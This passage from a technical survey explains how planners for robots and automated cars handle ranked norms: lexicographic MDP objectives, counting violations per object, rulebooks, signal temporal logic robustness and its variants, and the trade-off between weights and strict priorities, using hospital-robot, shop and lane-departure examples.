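$$R(x,u,x')=\mathrm{Sat}(\Phi,x')-\mathrm{Sat}(\Phi,x)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are successive states of the product MDP and $u$ is the action. The changes add up to the final vector minus the initial vector, and the agent can't influence the initial vector. The sum is not discounted, so a theft counts the same whenever it happens.

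In the shop example, every action has a certain result, so two plans can differ on the ban only by a whole theft. When outcomes are uncertain, the plans are compared on averages that include probabilities, and a difference of one in a million in the probability of theft is enough to decide between them. The objective therefore rules out trading any increase in the probability of theft for goods, which is far more demanding than the common moral view that no theft should be traded for goods.

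### Counting the objects for which a rule fails

A robot that can't keep a rule for every object should still keep it for as many as possible. The 2019 paper handles this with violation enumeration language, which extends LTL with facts about objects, such as $\textit{holding}(o)$. An object variable can mean "every" or "some", as in ordinary logic, or be "costly". The violation cost of a rule with one costly variable is the number of objects for which the rule fails. With several costly variables, the cost is the number of combinations for which it fails, so a rule about each nurse and each patient can fail up to 12 times on a ward with three nurses and four patients.

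In the example, a shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. Angle brackets mark the costly variable in its two rules:

$$\langle o\rangle.\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{leave}\wedge\textit{holding}(o)\wedge\neg\textit{bought}(o))$$

$$\langle o\rangle.\ \mathbf{F}\,(\textit{leave}\wedge\textit{holding}(o))$$

The higher-priority rule (priority 1) forbids shoplifting. The lower-priority rule (priority 0) requires the robot to leave with as many objects as it can.

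| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy one object and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Two plans involve no theft, and buying one object leaves less behind than buying nothing. Buying the glasses ties with buying the watch, and the robot in the paper buys the glasses. If both rules had the same priority, the robot would steal the watch whenever theft weighed less than leaving an object behind.

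The costly variable matters as much as the priorities here. If the goal used "every object" instead, it would fail as soon as one object was missing. The robot can't lawfully bring both objects, so buying one would be no better than buying none, and the robot would have no reason to shop. If the ban used "every object", a robot that had stolen the watch could also take the glasses without making its violation worse.

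In 2020, Kasenberg and colleagues explained a costly variable as shorthand for a separate norm about each object, all with the same weight and priority. The shorthand is convenient to write but takes a lot of computation, because two rules that each cover 20 objects become 40 norms for the product MDP to track.

### After the first breach

The 2018 planner added a norm's weight at every step on which the agent suspended it, while the later planner counts each violation once. This simplifies planning because the agent no longer chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm, so the number of actions no longer doubles with every norm. It also no longer matters how long a time step is or whether a label like *robotDamaged* stays true after the damage.

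The drawback is that nothing discourages the agent from breaking the same norm again. Suppose the hospital robot has just struck someone in the crowded corridor. Another group of people is ahead, and if the robot drives on, it has a 0.5 probability of striking one of them. It can avoid them by crossing one cell of the quiet ward, which it has not yet entered.

| Next move | Added cost, counting every breach | Added cost, counting each norm once |
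| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive through the group | 250 | 0 |
| Cut through the ward | 1 | 1 |

If each norm counts only once, the robot drives into the group to keep the ward quiet. Ranking the collision norm above all others doesn't help, because both moves tie on that norm and the choice then depends on the lower-ranked one.

A norm that is certain to fail has no effect on the robot's behavior from the start. In the simplest vacuum scenario, the robot can't satisfy $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{roomsClean}$, so every policy gets a satisfaction level of $-1$ and the robot has no reason to vacuum. The 2018 planner, by contrast, kept the robot cleaning in this situation.

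Violation enumeration language partly solves this problem. The rule $\langle p\rangle.\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{struck}(p)$ counts the people the robot hits, so hitting a second person adds another violation, but hitting the same person again does not. If each cell of the ward is an object, every cell the robot enters counts as a violation, but the robot can then stand in one cell all night and incur only one. Where repetition matters, an engineer can instead count each violation at each step and keep a separate running total for every priority. The solution to the hospital example below counts steps in the ward this way.

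### The hospital robot, by weight and by rank

With the original weights, the expected costs of the robot's three options are:

- Quiet route: $6\times1+0.0001\times500=6.05$
- Crowded route: $0.01\times500=5$
- Waiting: $10$

A planner that minimises expected cost takes the crowded route, despite a one-in-a-hundred chance of striking a person, because six steps in the ward would have a slightly higher expected cost.

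If the collision norm ranks first, delivery second and the ward third, the robot waits, because the probability of striking someone is 0.0001 on the quiet route, 0.01 on the other route and 0 if it waits. The late medicine and the ward don't affect the choice, since a lower norm counts only when options tie on every norm above it. If delivery came first and collisions second, the two routes would tie on delivery and the robot would take the quiet one because it is safer.

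Raising the collision weight moves the expected-cost planner through the same three options:

| Collision weight | Quiet route | Crowded route | Waiting | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 6.05 | 5 | 10 | Crowded route |
| 1,000 | 6.10 | 10 | 10 | Quiet route |
| 10,000 | 7 | 100 | 10 | Quiet route |
| 100,000 | 16 | 1,000 | 10 | Waiting |

The planner prefers the quiet route to the crowded one once the weight on collisions exceeds about 606, where the extra 0.0099 probability of a collision counts as much as six steps in the ward. Above 40,000, it prefers waiting to the quiet route, as a planner with a strict priority on collisions would.

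Making the higher weight greater than the sum of the lower ones falls far short of this. Delivery and six steps in the ward carry a total weight of at most 16, so this method would allow a collision weight of 17. The crowded route would then have an expected penalty of 0.17, and the robot would take it. The method works when outcomes are certain, as in the shop, because a plan then either includes the worse breach or doesn't.

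Almost any movement near people carries some risk, so a robot that ranks safety strictly above its other norms might hardly ever leave its dock. Later work tries to meet this objection by allowing a little slack in the ranking.

### How large a weight has to be

For a weight $W$ on collisions to reproduce the strict order, even the smallest reduction in the probability of a collision must be worth more than anything the robot could save on the lower norms by giving it up. Between waiting and the quiet route, the probability differs by $\Delta p=0.0001$ and the other costs differ by $\Delta C=10-6=4$, so the condition is

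$$W>\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta p}=\frac{4}{0.0001}=40{,}000$$

Better sensors raise the required weight. If they cut the risk on the quiet route to one in a million, the robot waits only if the weight is above 4 million. A robot with a fixed weight of 100,000 would have waited before the upgrade but would drive through the ward after it. Many people would welcome that change, but a strict order does not allow it.

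Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and Nonpreemptive Multi-objective Programming*, proved that suitable weights exist for every linear problem with ranked objectives. A finite MDP becomes such a problem if one describes a policy by the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. Expected costs and the constraints that link these numbers are then linear. The numbers must also be finite, which they are if there is discounting or if every run is certain to end.

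*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives an explicit size for the weights. Suppose $k$ objectives $c_1^\top x,\dots,c_k^\top x$ are to be minimised in order of importance, subject to $Ax\ge b$, and $A$ and all the $c_j$ contain only whole numbers. Minimising the single sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}N^{k-j}\,c_j^\top x\qquad\text{with}\qquad N\ \ge\ 3\,\Delta(A)\,\max_j\lVert c_j\rVert_1$$

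then gives exactly the same solutions. $\Delta(A)$ is the largest determinant, ignoring signs, of any square block of $A$, and $\lVert c_j\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $c_j$.

The proof starts from a solution that is not the best in the strict order. Moving in some direction with whole-number entries no larger than $\Delta(A)$ always improves it. Along that direction, the most important objective that changes falls by at least 1, because the change is a whole number. Each objective below it rises by at most $N/3$. The next objective down has a weight $N$ times smaller, so its rise offsets at most a third of the improvement, and those further down offset far less.

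Rare events make the weight larger because probabilities must be scaled to whole numbers, so a probability of 0.0001 has to be multiplied by 10,000. In the hospital example, suppose delivery and the ward share the lower level. A policy is a mixture of the three options, for which $\Delta(A)=1$. The scaled collision probabilities of 1, 100 and 0 sum to 101, and the lower-level costs of 6, 0 and 10 sum to 16. So $N=303$ is large enough, and the collision weight is $303\times10{,}000$, or 3.03 million. This weight is safe but about 76 times larger than necessary.

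Earlier weights for such problems depended on $b$, which in an MDP contains the probabilities of the starting states. The new bound is independent of $b$, so one set of weights works wherever the robot starts.

If the robot can choose from a continuous range, there may be no finite weight that is large enough. Suppose it picks a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, with a collision probability of $0.01x^2$ and a lateness penalty of $10(1-x)$. The strict order requires it to stand still. With a weight $W$ above 500 on collision probability, the weighted sum is lowest at $x=500/W$, so a larger weight makes the robot slower but never stops it. This happens because the differences in collision probability between speeds can be arbitrarily small.

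Very large weights can also make calculations numerically unstable, according to *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022), the manual of a commercial solver. It also warns that the solver may ignore objectives with very small weights. The solver therefore offers priorities as well. It solves for the objectives in descending order of priority and uses weights only among those with the same priority, as Kasenberg and colleagues chose to do for norms.

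### Solving one priority at a time

Such methods for MDPs are older than the work on norms. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) traces them to Mitten in 1974, for decisions with a fixed number of steps, and to Sobel in 1975, for decisions without one. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error.

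The usual method starts at the top and removes actions as it goes down. Let $A_0(s)$ be all the actions in state $s$. For each level $i$, counted from the most important, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the lowest expected cost at that level if the agent takes action $a$ and afterwards uses only actions that survived the levels above. The next set is

$$A_i(s)=\Big\{a\in A_{i-1}(s)\ :\ Q_i(s,a)=\min_{b\in A_{i-1}(s)}Q_i(s,b)\Big\}$$

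The agent then chooses any action from the last set. Each level is an ordinary planning problem on a smaller MDP, so computation grows only linearly with the number of levels. But tracking many norms still makes the product MDP large.

A lower level affects the choice only when several actions tie on every level above it. Gábor and colleagues give the example of a hungry donkey standing between two plates of food, afraid that someone will steal from one while it eats from the other. If the donkey always wants more food, theft hardly ever affects its choice. They therefore cap the value of food at the amount the donkey needs to survive. Many policies then tie on food, and the donkey can choose the one that loses the fewest plates. To calculate with the cap, they apply it at every step instead of once to the total. This gives a lower bound on the true value, and they acknowledge that it may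 miss the best policy.

They prove that, under conditions that discounting helps to satisfy, there is an optimal policy with one fixed action per state, and that choosing the best action in each state according to the optimal values gives such a policy. However, their argument that repeated updates find those values has a gap. They reason that the set of best actions at the top level must eventually stop changing, but the final set can be wrong.

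With a discount factor of 0.5, suppose one action earns a single reward of 1 immediately, and another earns nothing at first and then 1 at every later step. The second action's discounted total is $0.5+0.25+\dots=1$, so the two are equally good at the top level. But a program that starts its estimates at zero and updates them iteratively always estimates the second action's value at slightly below 1, so it discards that action even if it is far better at the next level down.

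Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a tolerance. Their agent keeps every action whose estimated value is within a small margin $\tau$ of the best, so in the example it keeps the second action once the estimate is close enough to 1. The method of Gábor and colleagues is the special case with $\tau=0$. Skalse and colleagues prove that their agent learns a policy that is optimal in the strict order if it discounts or every run is certain to end, and if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest nonzero difference between the true values of any two actions. They also give algorithms that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and prove that these also converge.

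The proof matters because such guarantees are rare. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier learning methods for ranked objectives as heuristics without guarantees, some of which may never reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does provide a guarantee when its conditions hold, but those conditions include a number that isn't available to a learning agent.

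In the hospital, that number is again 0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the probability of a collision, the robot would treat the quiet route as no less safe than waiting, and would go through the ward to satisfy the delivery norm. To detect this difference, a planner with weights needs a collision weight above 40,000, and a planner with strict priorities needs a tolerance below 0.0001. Small errors also accumulate over a run, so an agent that gives up as much as $\tau$ at every step can lose up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $100\tau$ with a discount factor of 0.99.

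### Waiting forever without giving anything up

The 2018 planner could put off a costly delivery forever, and removing actions level by level has a similar fault when there is no discounting and the top norm requires the agent to bring something about. Suppose the hospital robot's top norm is $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$, with no deadline, and the ban on the quiet ward comes below it. The only way to the patient leads through the ward. From the hall, the robot can go or wait:

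| Action | Highest probability of delivering | Lowest cost at the ward level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Go | 1 | 1 |

Waiting keeps the probability at 1 because the robot can still go later, so both actions pass the top level. At the next level, the program removes going because waiting violates the lower norm less. The robot then stays in the hall forever and never delivers the medicine, which breaks the higher norm for the sake of the lower one. The program fails because it checks actions one at a time, and waiting is harmful only when repeated forever. The ranking is not at fault, since it places any policy that delivers above one that doesn't.

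Kasenberg and colleagues use an undiscounted objective and suggest a penalty of 1 per step at the lowest priority if the user wants the shortest run. With level-by-level removal, the program discards going before it considers this penalty. The penalty helps if the program compares whole vectors in each round. If going takes one step, its totals for delivery, the ward and time are $(1,-1,-1)$, while waiting for a step and then going gives $(1,-1,-2)$, so the robot goes. Their example avoids the problem because a run ends when the robot leaves the shop.

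Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, study this failure for a robot that must reach a target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, in the fewest steps. Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the target from state $s$. Their algorithm works in two stages:

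1. It removes the states with $V(s)=0$ and every action that lowers the probability of success. It then changes the remaining transition probabilities to
$$P'(s,a,s')=P(s,a,s')\cdot\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}$$
2. It finds the policy with the fewest expected steps to the target in this smaller MDP.

The new probabilities describe only the runs that succeed. If a robot on ice reaches safe ground with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into a hole, then $V(s)=0.9$ before the move and $V(s')=1$ on safe ground. The new probability of reaching safe ground is $0.9\times1/0.9=1$, and the new probability of falling into the hole is 0. A policy that waits forever can still be available after actions are removed, but it takes infinitely many steps to reach the target, so the second stage rejects it. They prove that the result is optimal in the strict order and that the algorithm takes polynomial time.

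Their experiments show that policies that are optimal for the top norm can differ enormously at the lower level. In the game Frozen Lake, a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. For one grid, the standard planning tool Storm returned a policy with the highest probability of success that took 345 steps on average, while their policy had the same probability and took 34. The slower policy had the robot circle in one area until it happened to slip out. On 100 random grids, Storm's policy took at least ten times as many steps in 69% of cases and at least a thousand times as many in 23%. Storm was solving only the top-level problem, so these results don't indicate a defect in the tool.

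The repair works only if every step carries a penalty. If the lower objective is to stay out of the quiet ward, waiting in the hall still carries no penalty, so the second stage would choose it again. An engineer would have to restrict the search to policies that reach the patient, or add a small penalty for each step at the same level as the ward norm.

Prohibitions don't have this problem, because a robot can't violate one by delaying forever, the way it can fail to make a delivery. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that any policy that uses only the best actions for avoiding bad states has the highest possible probability of avoiding them. The hospital robot's original norms are all safety formulas, including the norm to deliver by the deadline, so removing actions level by level is sound for them.

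Discounting would also stop the robot from waiting in the hall, because later deliveries would count for less. But because delivery has strict priority, the robot would then cross any amount of the quiet ward to deliver the medicine one step earlier. With a deadline, it can take a longer route around the ward whenever there is time.

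## Measuring the size and length of a violation in vehicle planning, 2019 to 2026

The planners described so far count violated steps, as weighted skipping does, or count each violated norm once. Either way, a car two centimetres over the centre line gets the same score as a car two metres over it. Automated cars often have to break a traffic rule, and the harm depends on how far and for how long they break it. Researchers in vehicle planning therefore developed finer measures.

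### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy define a rule as any function $r$ that assigns a number to each possible course of events, which includes the movements of everyone on the road. The number is zero if the car complies and grows with the violation.

They give three ways to score violations of a 45 km/h speed limit. The first gives a score of 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit, so a car that has to speed once has no reason to slow down again. The second measures the time spent above the limit. The third multiplies that time by the highest excess, so one short peak raises the score for the whole period. A car that drives at 46 km/h for 59 seconds and 65 km/h for one second scores $60\times20=1{,}200$, the same as a car that drives at 65 km/h for the full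 minute. Adding up the excess second by second would give 79 for the first car and 1,200 for the second.

For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. With this measure, a car still has a reason to brake when it can no longer avoid a collision.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial ranking. One rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or the engineer can leave them unranked relative to each other. A course of events $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on some higher-ranked rule:

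$$x\lesssim y\iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y) \text{ there is an } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle ahead and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
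| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and path length lowest, with the lane and clearance rules in between and unranked relative to each other. Paths b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since each does better on one of the two middle rules. If the developers later rank the lane rule above clearance, b becomes the best path. If they rank clearance above the lane rule, c does. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a ranking this way never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A national regulator could therefore publish an incomplete rulebook and let manufacturers complete it. Once every pair of rules has an order, the comparison is lexicographic, as in the earlier planners.

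A rule can in principle use any measure of violation, but the planner has to be able to compute with it. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) uses temporal formulas with weights and priorities, and only two measures: the time spent in a bad state and the number of bad transitions. Both add up along the edges of a graph of sampled positions, so the planner can extend a path without rescoring the whole path. With these measures, the plan approaches the best one as the number of samples grows, but the researchers warn that some other measures lose this guarantee.

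### Signal temporal logic

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. It applies temporal operators to continuous quantities such as speed or distance. STL uses comparisons such as "the distance to the wall is at least 0.1 metres" in place of LTL's basic facts, such as *ward*. Its operators can also have time limits, so $\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}$ means "within five steps".

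STL has a built-in measure called robustness, the margin by which a formula holds or fails. One writes each comparison as $p(y,k)\ge0$, where $y$ is the trajectory and $k$ the time step, and its robustness $\eta$ is the value of $p$. The other values follow from it:

$$\eta^{\neg\varphi}=-\eta^{\varphi},\qquad \eta^{\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2}=\min(\eta^{\varphi_1},\eta^{\varphi_2}),\qquad \eta^{\mathbf{G}\varphi}=\min_k\,\eta^{\varphi}(y,k),\qquad \eta^{\mathbf{F}\varphi}=\max_k\,\eta^{\varphi}(y,k)$$

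Suppose the hospital robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and its distances over four steps are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The margins are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. The rule's robustness is the lowest margin, −0.2, so the robot violated the rule by 20 centimetres at the worst moment. If the robot only had to keep that distance at one or more steps, the robustness would be the highest margin, 0.3.

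Taking the minimum margin can mislead when one formula mixes units. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall while the temperature stays above 18 degrees. If the robot is 2 centimetres too close and the room is 10 degrees too cold, the margins are −20 and −10, so the robustness is −20 and reflects only the trivial distance breach. Ranking the two requirements as separate rules avoids the problem.

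The minimum over time also ignores duration. Halder and Althoff (2022), in *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, plan speeds for a driverless shuttle on a fixed path. Under standard robustness, a shuttle that exceeds the speed limit briefly scores the same as one that reaches the same top speed and never slows down again. They therefore replace the minimum with a sum over the planning period, in which $\Delta t$ is the length of a step:

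$$\eta^{\mathbf{G}\varphi}=\sum_k \min\big(0,\eta^{\varphi}(y,k)\big)\,\Delta t$$

Because this sum grows step by step, A\*, a standard shortest-path search, can compare paths rule by rule down a list of 32 rules. In one test, the shuttle is blocking an emergency vehicle while waiting at a red light. The list ranks clearing the way above obeying the light, so the shuttle moves slowly into the intersection.

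### Two cars over the line

The choice of measure can decide which of two violations counts as worse. Suppose one car strays 2 metres over a line for 1 second, and another strays 0.5 metres over it for 10 seconds:

| Measure | 2 metres for 1 second | 0.5 metres for 10 seconds | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest departure (metres) | 2 | 0.5 | first car |
| Departure summed over time (metre-seconds) | 2 | 5 | second car |
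| Duration (seconds) | 1 | 10 | second car |

If oncoming traffic has room to pass a car that is half a metre over the line, but not one that is two metres over it, the greatest distance over the line is the better measure of danger. However, penalising only that distance gives the planner no incentive to return the first car to its lane promptly, because the penalty does not increase the longer the car stays out.

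### A joint measure of distance and time

In April 2026, a planner from the Technical University of Munich and the car-parts maker ZF combined the two. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, change only the value of a basic comparison and keep the usual minimum and maximum for the operators. If the trajectory violates the comparison at step $k$, its value becomes

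$$\varrho(y,k)=-\max_{\tau}\Big(w\,\frac{\tau}{K}+|p(y,k+\tau)|\Big)$$

where $\tau$ covers the steps for which the violation continues without a break, $K$ is the number of steps in the plan, and $w$ sets the importance of time. For an "always" rule, the minimum over $k$ picks out the start of the worst stretch. The violation cost is therefore the highest value that the departure plus a charge for the time since the stretch began ever reaches.

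If each second in violation adds $r$ metres to the score, the two cars score about $2+r$ and $0.5+10r$, so the second is worse only when $r$ is above 1/6. In their road tests, Halder and colleagues set $w=15$ and plan 15 steps of 0.2 seconds, so each step in violation counts as much as an extra metre of departure. This makes $r$ 5 metres per second, far above 1/6.

The plans cover only three seconds, so the planner would count at most three of the second car's ten seconds of departure. The second car's joint score would still be higher, at about 15.5 against 7. But if departure were summed over time, the three-second limit would reverse the order, because half a metre for three seconds comes to only 1.5 metre-seconds, against 2 for the first car.

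Because the joint measure is a maximum, a second, milder departure in the same plan does not raise the score. The score also depends on the order of events within a departure. Suppose the measure adds 0.1 metres for each second the car has been over the line, and the car spends one second 2 metres over and nine seconds 0.5 metres over. The score is 2.1 if the 2-metre part comes first and 3 if it comes last.

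Averaging the violations over time would avoid these oddities, and several STL measures do so. Halder and colleagues object that these measures also average across the parts of a compound rule. If a car badly violates one part, with a margin of −100, and barely satisfies the other, with a margin of 0.1, one such measure returns −50, whereas the joint measure keeps the worse part at full size.

### From ranked rules to a single number

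Instead of solving for one rule at a time and fixing each result before the next, Halder and colleagues solve only once, because their costs are slow to evaluate. They first round each rule's violation cost $c_i$ to a level $\tilde c_i$ between 0 and $m_i$. Level 0 means full compliance, and the top level has no upper limit. They then combine the levels as

$$s(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde c_i(y)\,2^{B_i},\qquad B_i=\sum_{j>i}b_j,\qquad b_i=\lceil\log_2(m_i+1)\rceil$$

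Here $b_i$ is the number of bits needed to write the levels of rule $i$. Multiplying by $2^{B_i}$ shifts those bits to the left, past the bits of every lower rule.

In their running example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first and has one level of violation, making progress ranks second and has six, and staying in the lane ranks third and has three. They need 1, 3 and 2 bits, so the multipliers are 32, 4 and 1:

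| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | In binary | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes, does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Passes, gets farthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

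The trajectory that passes and returns has the lowest number. The order is always lexicographic because all the lower rules together can add at most $2^{B_i}-1$, which is less than one level of rule $i$ adds.

These multipliers are ordinary weights. They are large enough even when the original costs are continuous, because costs that still differ after rounding differ by at least one level. The road tests use twelve rules, two with one level of violation and ten with 31. The number therefore takes $2\times1+10\times5=52$ bits and fits in a standard 64-bit integer.

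### What rounding loses

Rounding costs to levels deliberately discards some precision. Suppose one plan violates two ranked rules at costs of 3.005 and 100, and another violates them at 3.006 and 2. Under a strict comparison of exact costs, the first plan wins because it does slightly better on the higher rule. If 3.005 and 3.006 round to the same level, the plans tie on that rule and the second wins on the lower one.

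The same rounding can also hide differences that matter. Two trajectories in the running example make different progress, but both fall into the interval from 5 to 7. The exact order ranks the one with more progress first, while the rounded order ranks the one that stays closer to its lane first. Halder and colleagues call this an order inversion.

The effect of rounding violations to discrete levels was measured on a simple problem that could be solved exactly. A point moves along a line for eight steps, by at most 1.35 per step, and eight ranked rules each require it to be above or below some threshold at one of the steps. In one example with five levels of violation per rule, the rounded solution broke the second rule more than necessary and so satisfied the third, which the exact solution could not. The excess violation averaged 0.9 per rule, with thresholds ranging from −3 to 3. Across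 10,000 random sets of thresholds, finer levels steadily reduced the excess. Giving every rule the same number of levels worked better than the two graded splits tested, once there were at least 40 levels in total.

Rounding also leaves the comparison very sensitive at the edges of the intervals. Costs of 6.99 and 7.01 can fall into different levels, and that difference then outranks everything lower in the priority order. The comparison is most sensitive at zero, because any violation, however small, is at least level 1.

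Violations at the top level can also differ in severity but receive the same score. In the road tests, the collision rule has only one level of violation, so a bump at walking pace scores the same as a crash at full speed. Once a collision is unavoidable, braking does not improve the car's score under this rule, which is the problem the kinetic-energy rule was meant to solve. Halder and colleagues note that the levels could be chosen differently. In their design, a safety operator or an automatic check should also approve each rule-breaking plan. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

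### The solver and the road tests

The combined number changes in jumps and is flat in between, so methods that follow a slope downhill don't work on it. Halder and colleagues adapt a sampling method called model predictive path integral control. It proceeds in 20 rounds:

1. Draw random variations on the current plan for steering and acceleration, 1,000 in the first round and 100 in the last.
2. Simulate the car for each variation and compute its number.
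3. Form a new plan as a weighted average of the variations, with the most weight on the lowest numbers.
4. Reduce the size of the variations and start the next round.

The program returns the best trajectory from any round. An earlier version also penalised strong steering and braking, which would have mixed an unranked preference into the ranked rules. The new version makes this penalty fade over the rounds. On the 10,000 simple problems, the changes reduced the average gap to the best possible number from 4.13% to 0.26%. This percentage barely reflects violations of the low-ranked rules, because their bits hardly affect the total when the car also violates a higher rule.

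The road tests use CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. In the most elaborate scenario, the car wants to turn left at a busy intersection while an ambulance approaches from behind. The car moves to the right, lets the ambulance pass and returns to its lane. It then starts to cross, but an impatient driver cuts in, so the car brakes hard and follows that driver through.

Halder and colleagues also compared the planner with solving for one rule at a time on 1,750 scenarios. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average, and the rule-by-rule method took 4.9 seconds. The rule-by-rule method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, and in the rest the two gave nearly identical results. The failures are due more to random sampling than to solving rule by rule. A solution always exists, because the best trajectory for one rule meets the conditions for the next, but the sampler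 discards every variation that misses those conditions and may have none left.

With the same number of samples, the solver matched or beat each of five alternatives in 74% to 93% of scenarios. The strongest alternative, a motion planner called Frenetix, found a better trajectory than the solver in about a quarter of the scenarios.

The evidence for the joint measure is mixed. In the intersection scenario, a measure based only on time made the car drive off the road and fail to return, and one based only on distance left it outside its lane. But two measures that average violations over time also distinguished well between trajectories and produced similar driving. The argument against those two depends on compound rules. The planner is also too slow for the schedule in the tests. It makes a new plan for every 0.2 seconds of driving, but each plan takes almost 0.4 seconds to compute on a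 workstation. Halder and colleagues leave tests on a real vehicle for future work.

### Which measures fit into an MDP

This planner assumes that each input has one known result and that other road users keep their current speed and direction. In an MDP, the planner has to average over outcomes, and it can do so efficiently only if the cost of a run is a sum of costs for single steps. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes and states the same restriction. Existing algorithms for planning with rulebooks apply only to expected values and to rules for which

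$$r(x_1\circ x_2)=r(x_1)+r(x_2)$$

where $x_1\circ x_2$ is one stretch of events followed by another.

Duration and summed departure pass this test, because the planner can read the current departure from the state and add it to the total. The number of separate departures also passes, because the planner can add one for each move from a compliant state to a violating one. The greatest departure fails. If one stretch reaches 2 metres and the next reaches 0.5, the greatest departure across both is 2, but adding the two maxima gives 2.5.

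The planner can still use the greatest departure if each state also records the largest departure so far. Let $d_t$ be the departure at step $t$ and $M_t$ the recorded maximum, which starts at zero. The planner then charges only for increases:

$$M_t=\max(M_{t-1},d_t),\qquad \text{cost at step } t = M_t-M_{t-1}$$

These charges add up to the final maximum, provided the planner does not discount them. For the joint measure, the state needs a timer for the current stretch as well as the highest score so far. Here is a short drive with one-second steps and a time charge of 1 metre per second, with the timer starting at zero:

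| Step | Departure | Added to the sum | Greatest so far | Added to the greatest | Timer | Joint score now | Added to the joint measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.5 | | 2 | | | 3 |

At step 4, the car is a metre over the line again, and only the summed measure increases. Counting each norm once also ignores repeat violations, whereas a measure of the worst departure does increase if a new departure is worse than every earlier one.

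The extra memory enlarges the product MDP. With 32 possible levels of departure and plans of 15 steps, one rule multiplies the number of states by up to:

| Measure | What the state must record | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration, or summed departure | nothing extra | 1 |
| Greatest departure | the greatest level so far | 32 |
| Joint measure, rounded to 32 levels | the timer and the highest level so far | 512 |
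| Total time multiplied by the highest excess | the total time and the highest level so far | 512 |

Tracking the greatest level so far for each of ten rules would multiply the number of states by $32^{10}$, or about $10^{15}$. This is a good reason to use sums when planning for many rules under uncertainty.

Rounding can remove this advantage. To compute the combined number, a planner must round the summed departure only at the end, so it has to record the exact running total. This is because two steps of 0.4 metre-seconds may each fall into the lowest level of violation while their sum falls into the next.

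Even with enough memory, averaging the combined number does not preserve the ranking of the rules. In the road tests, a collision counts 32 times as much as one level of violation of the next rule, making way for ambulances. A planner that minimised the expected number would therefore accept up to a 3% chance of a collision to avoid one level of violation of the ambulance rule.

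## Learning to obey ranked norms through penalties, 2019 to 2026

Most of the planners described so far require the probability of each outcome in advance. For the hospital robot, an engineer has to specify that the crowded corridor leads to a collision one time in a hundred. A reinforcement learning agent starts without these probabilities. It tries actions, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives.

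The usual method is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

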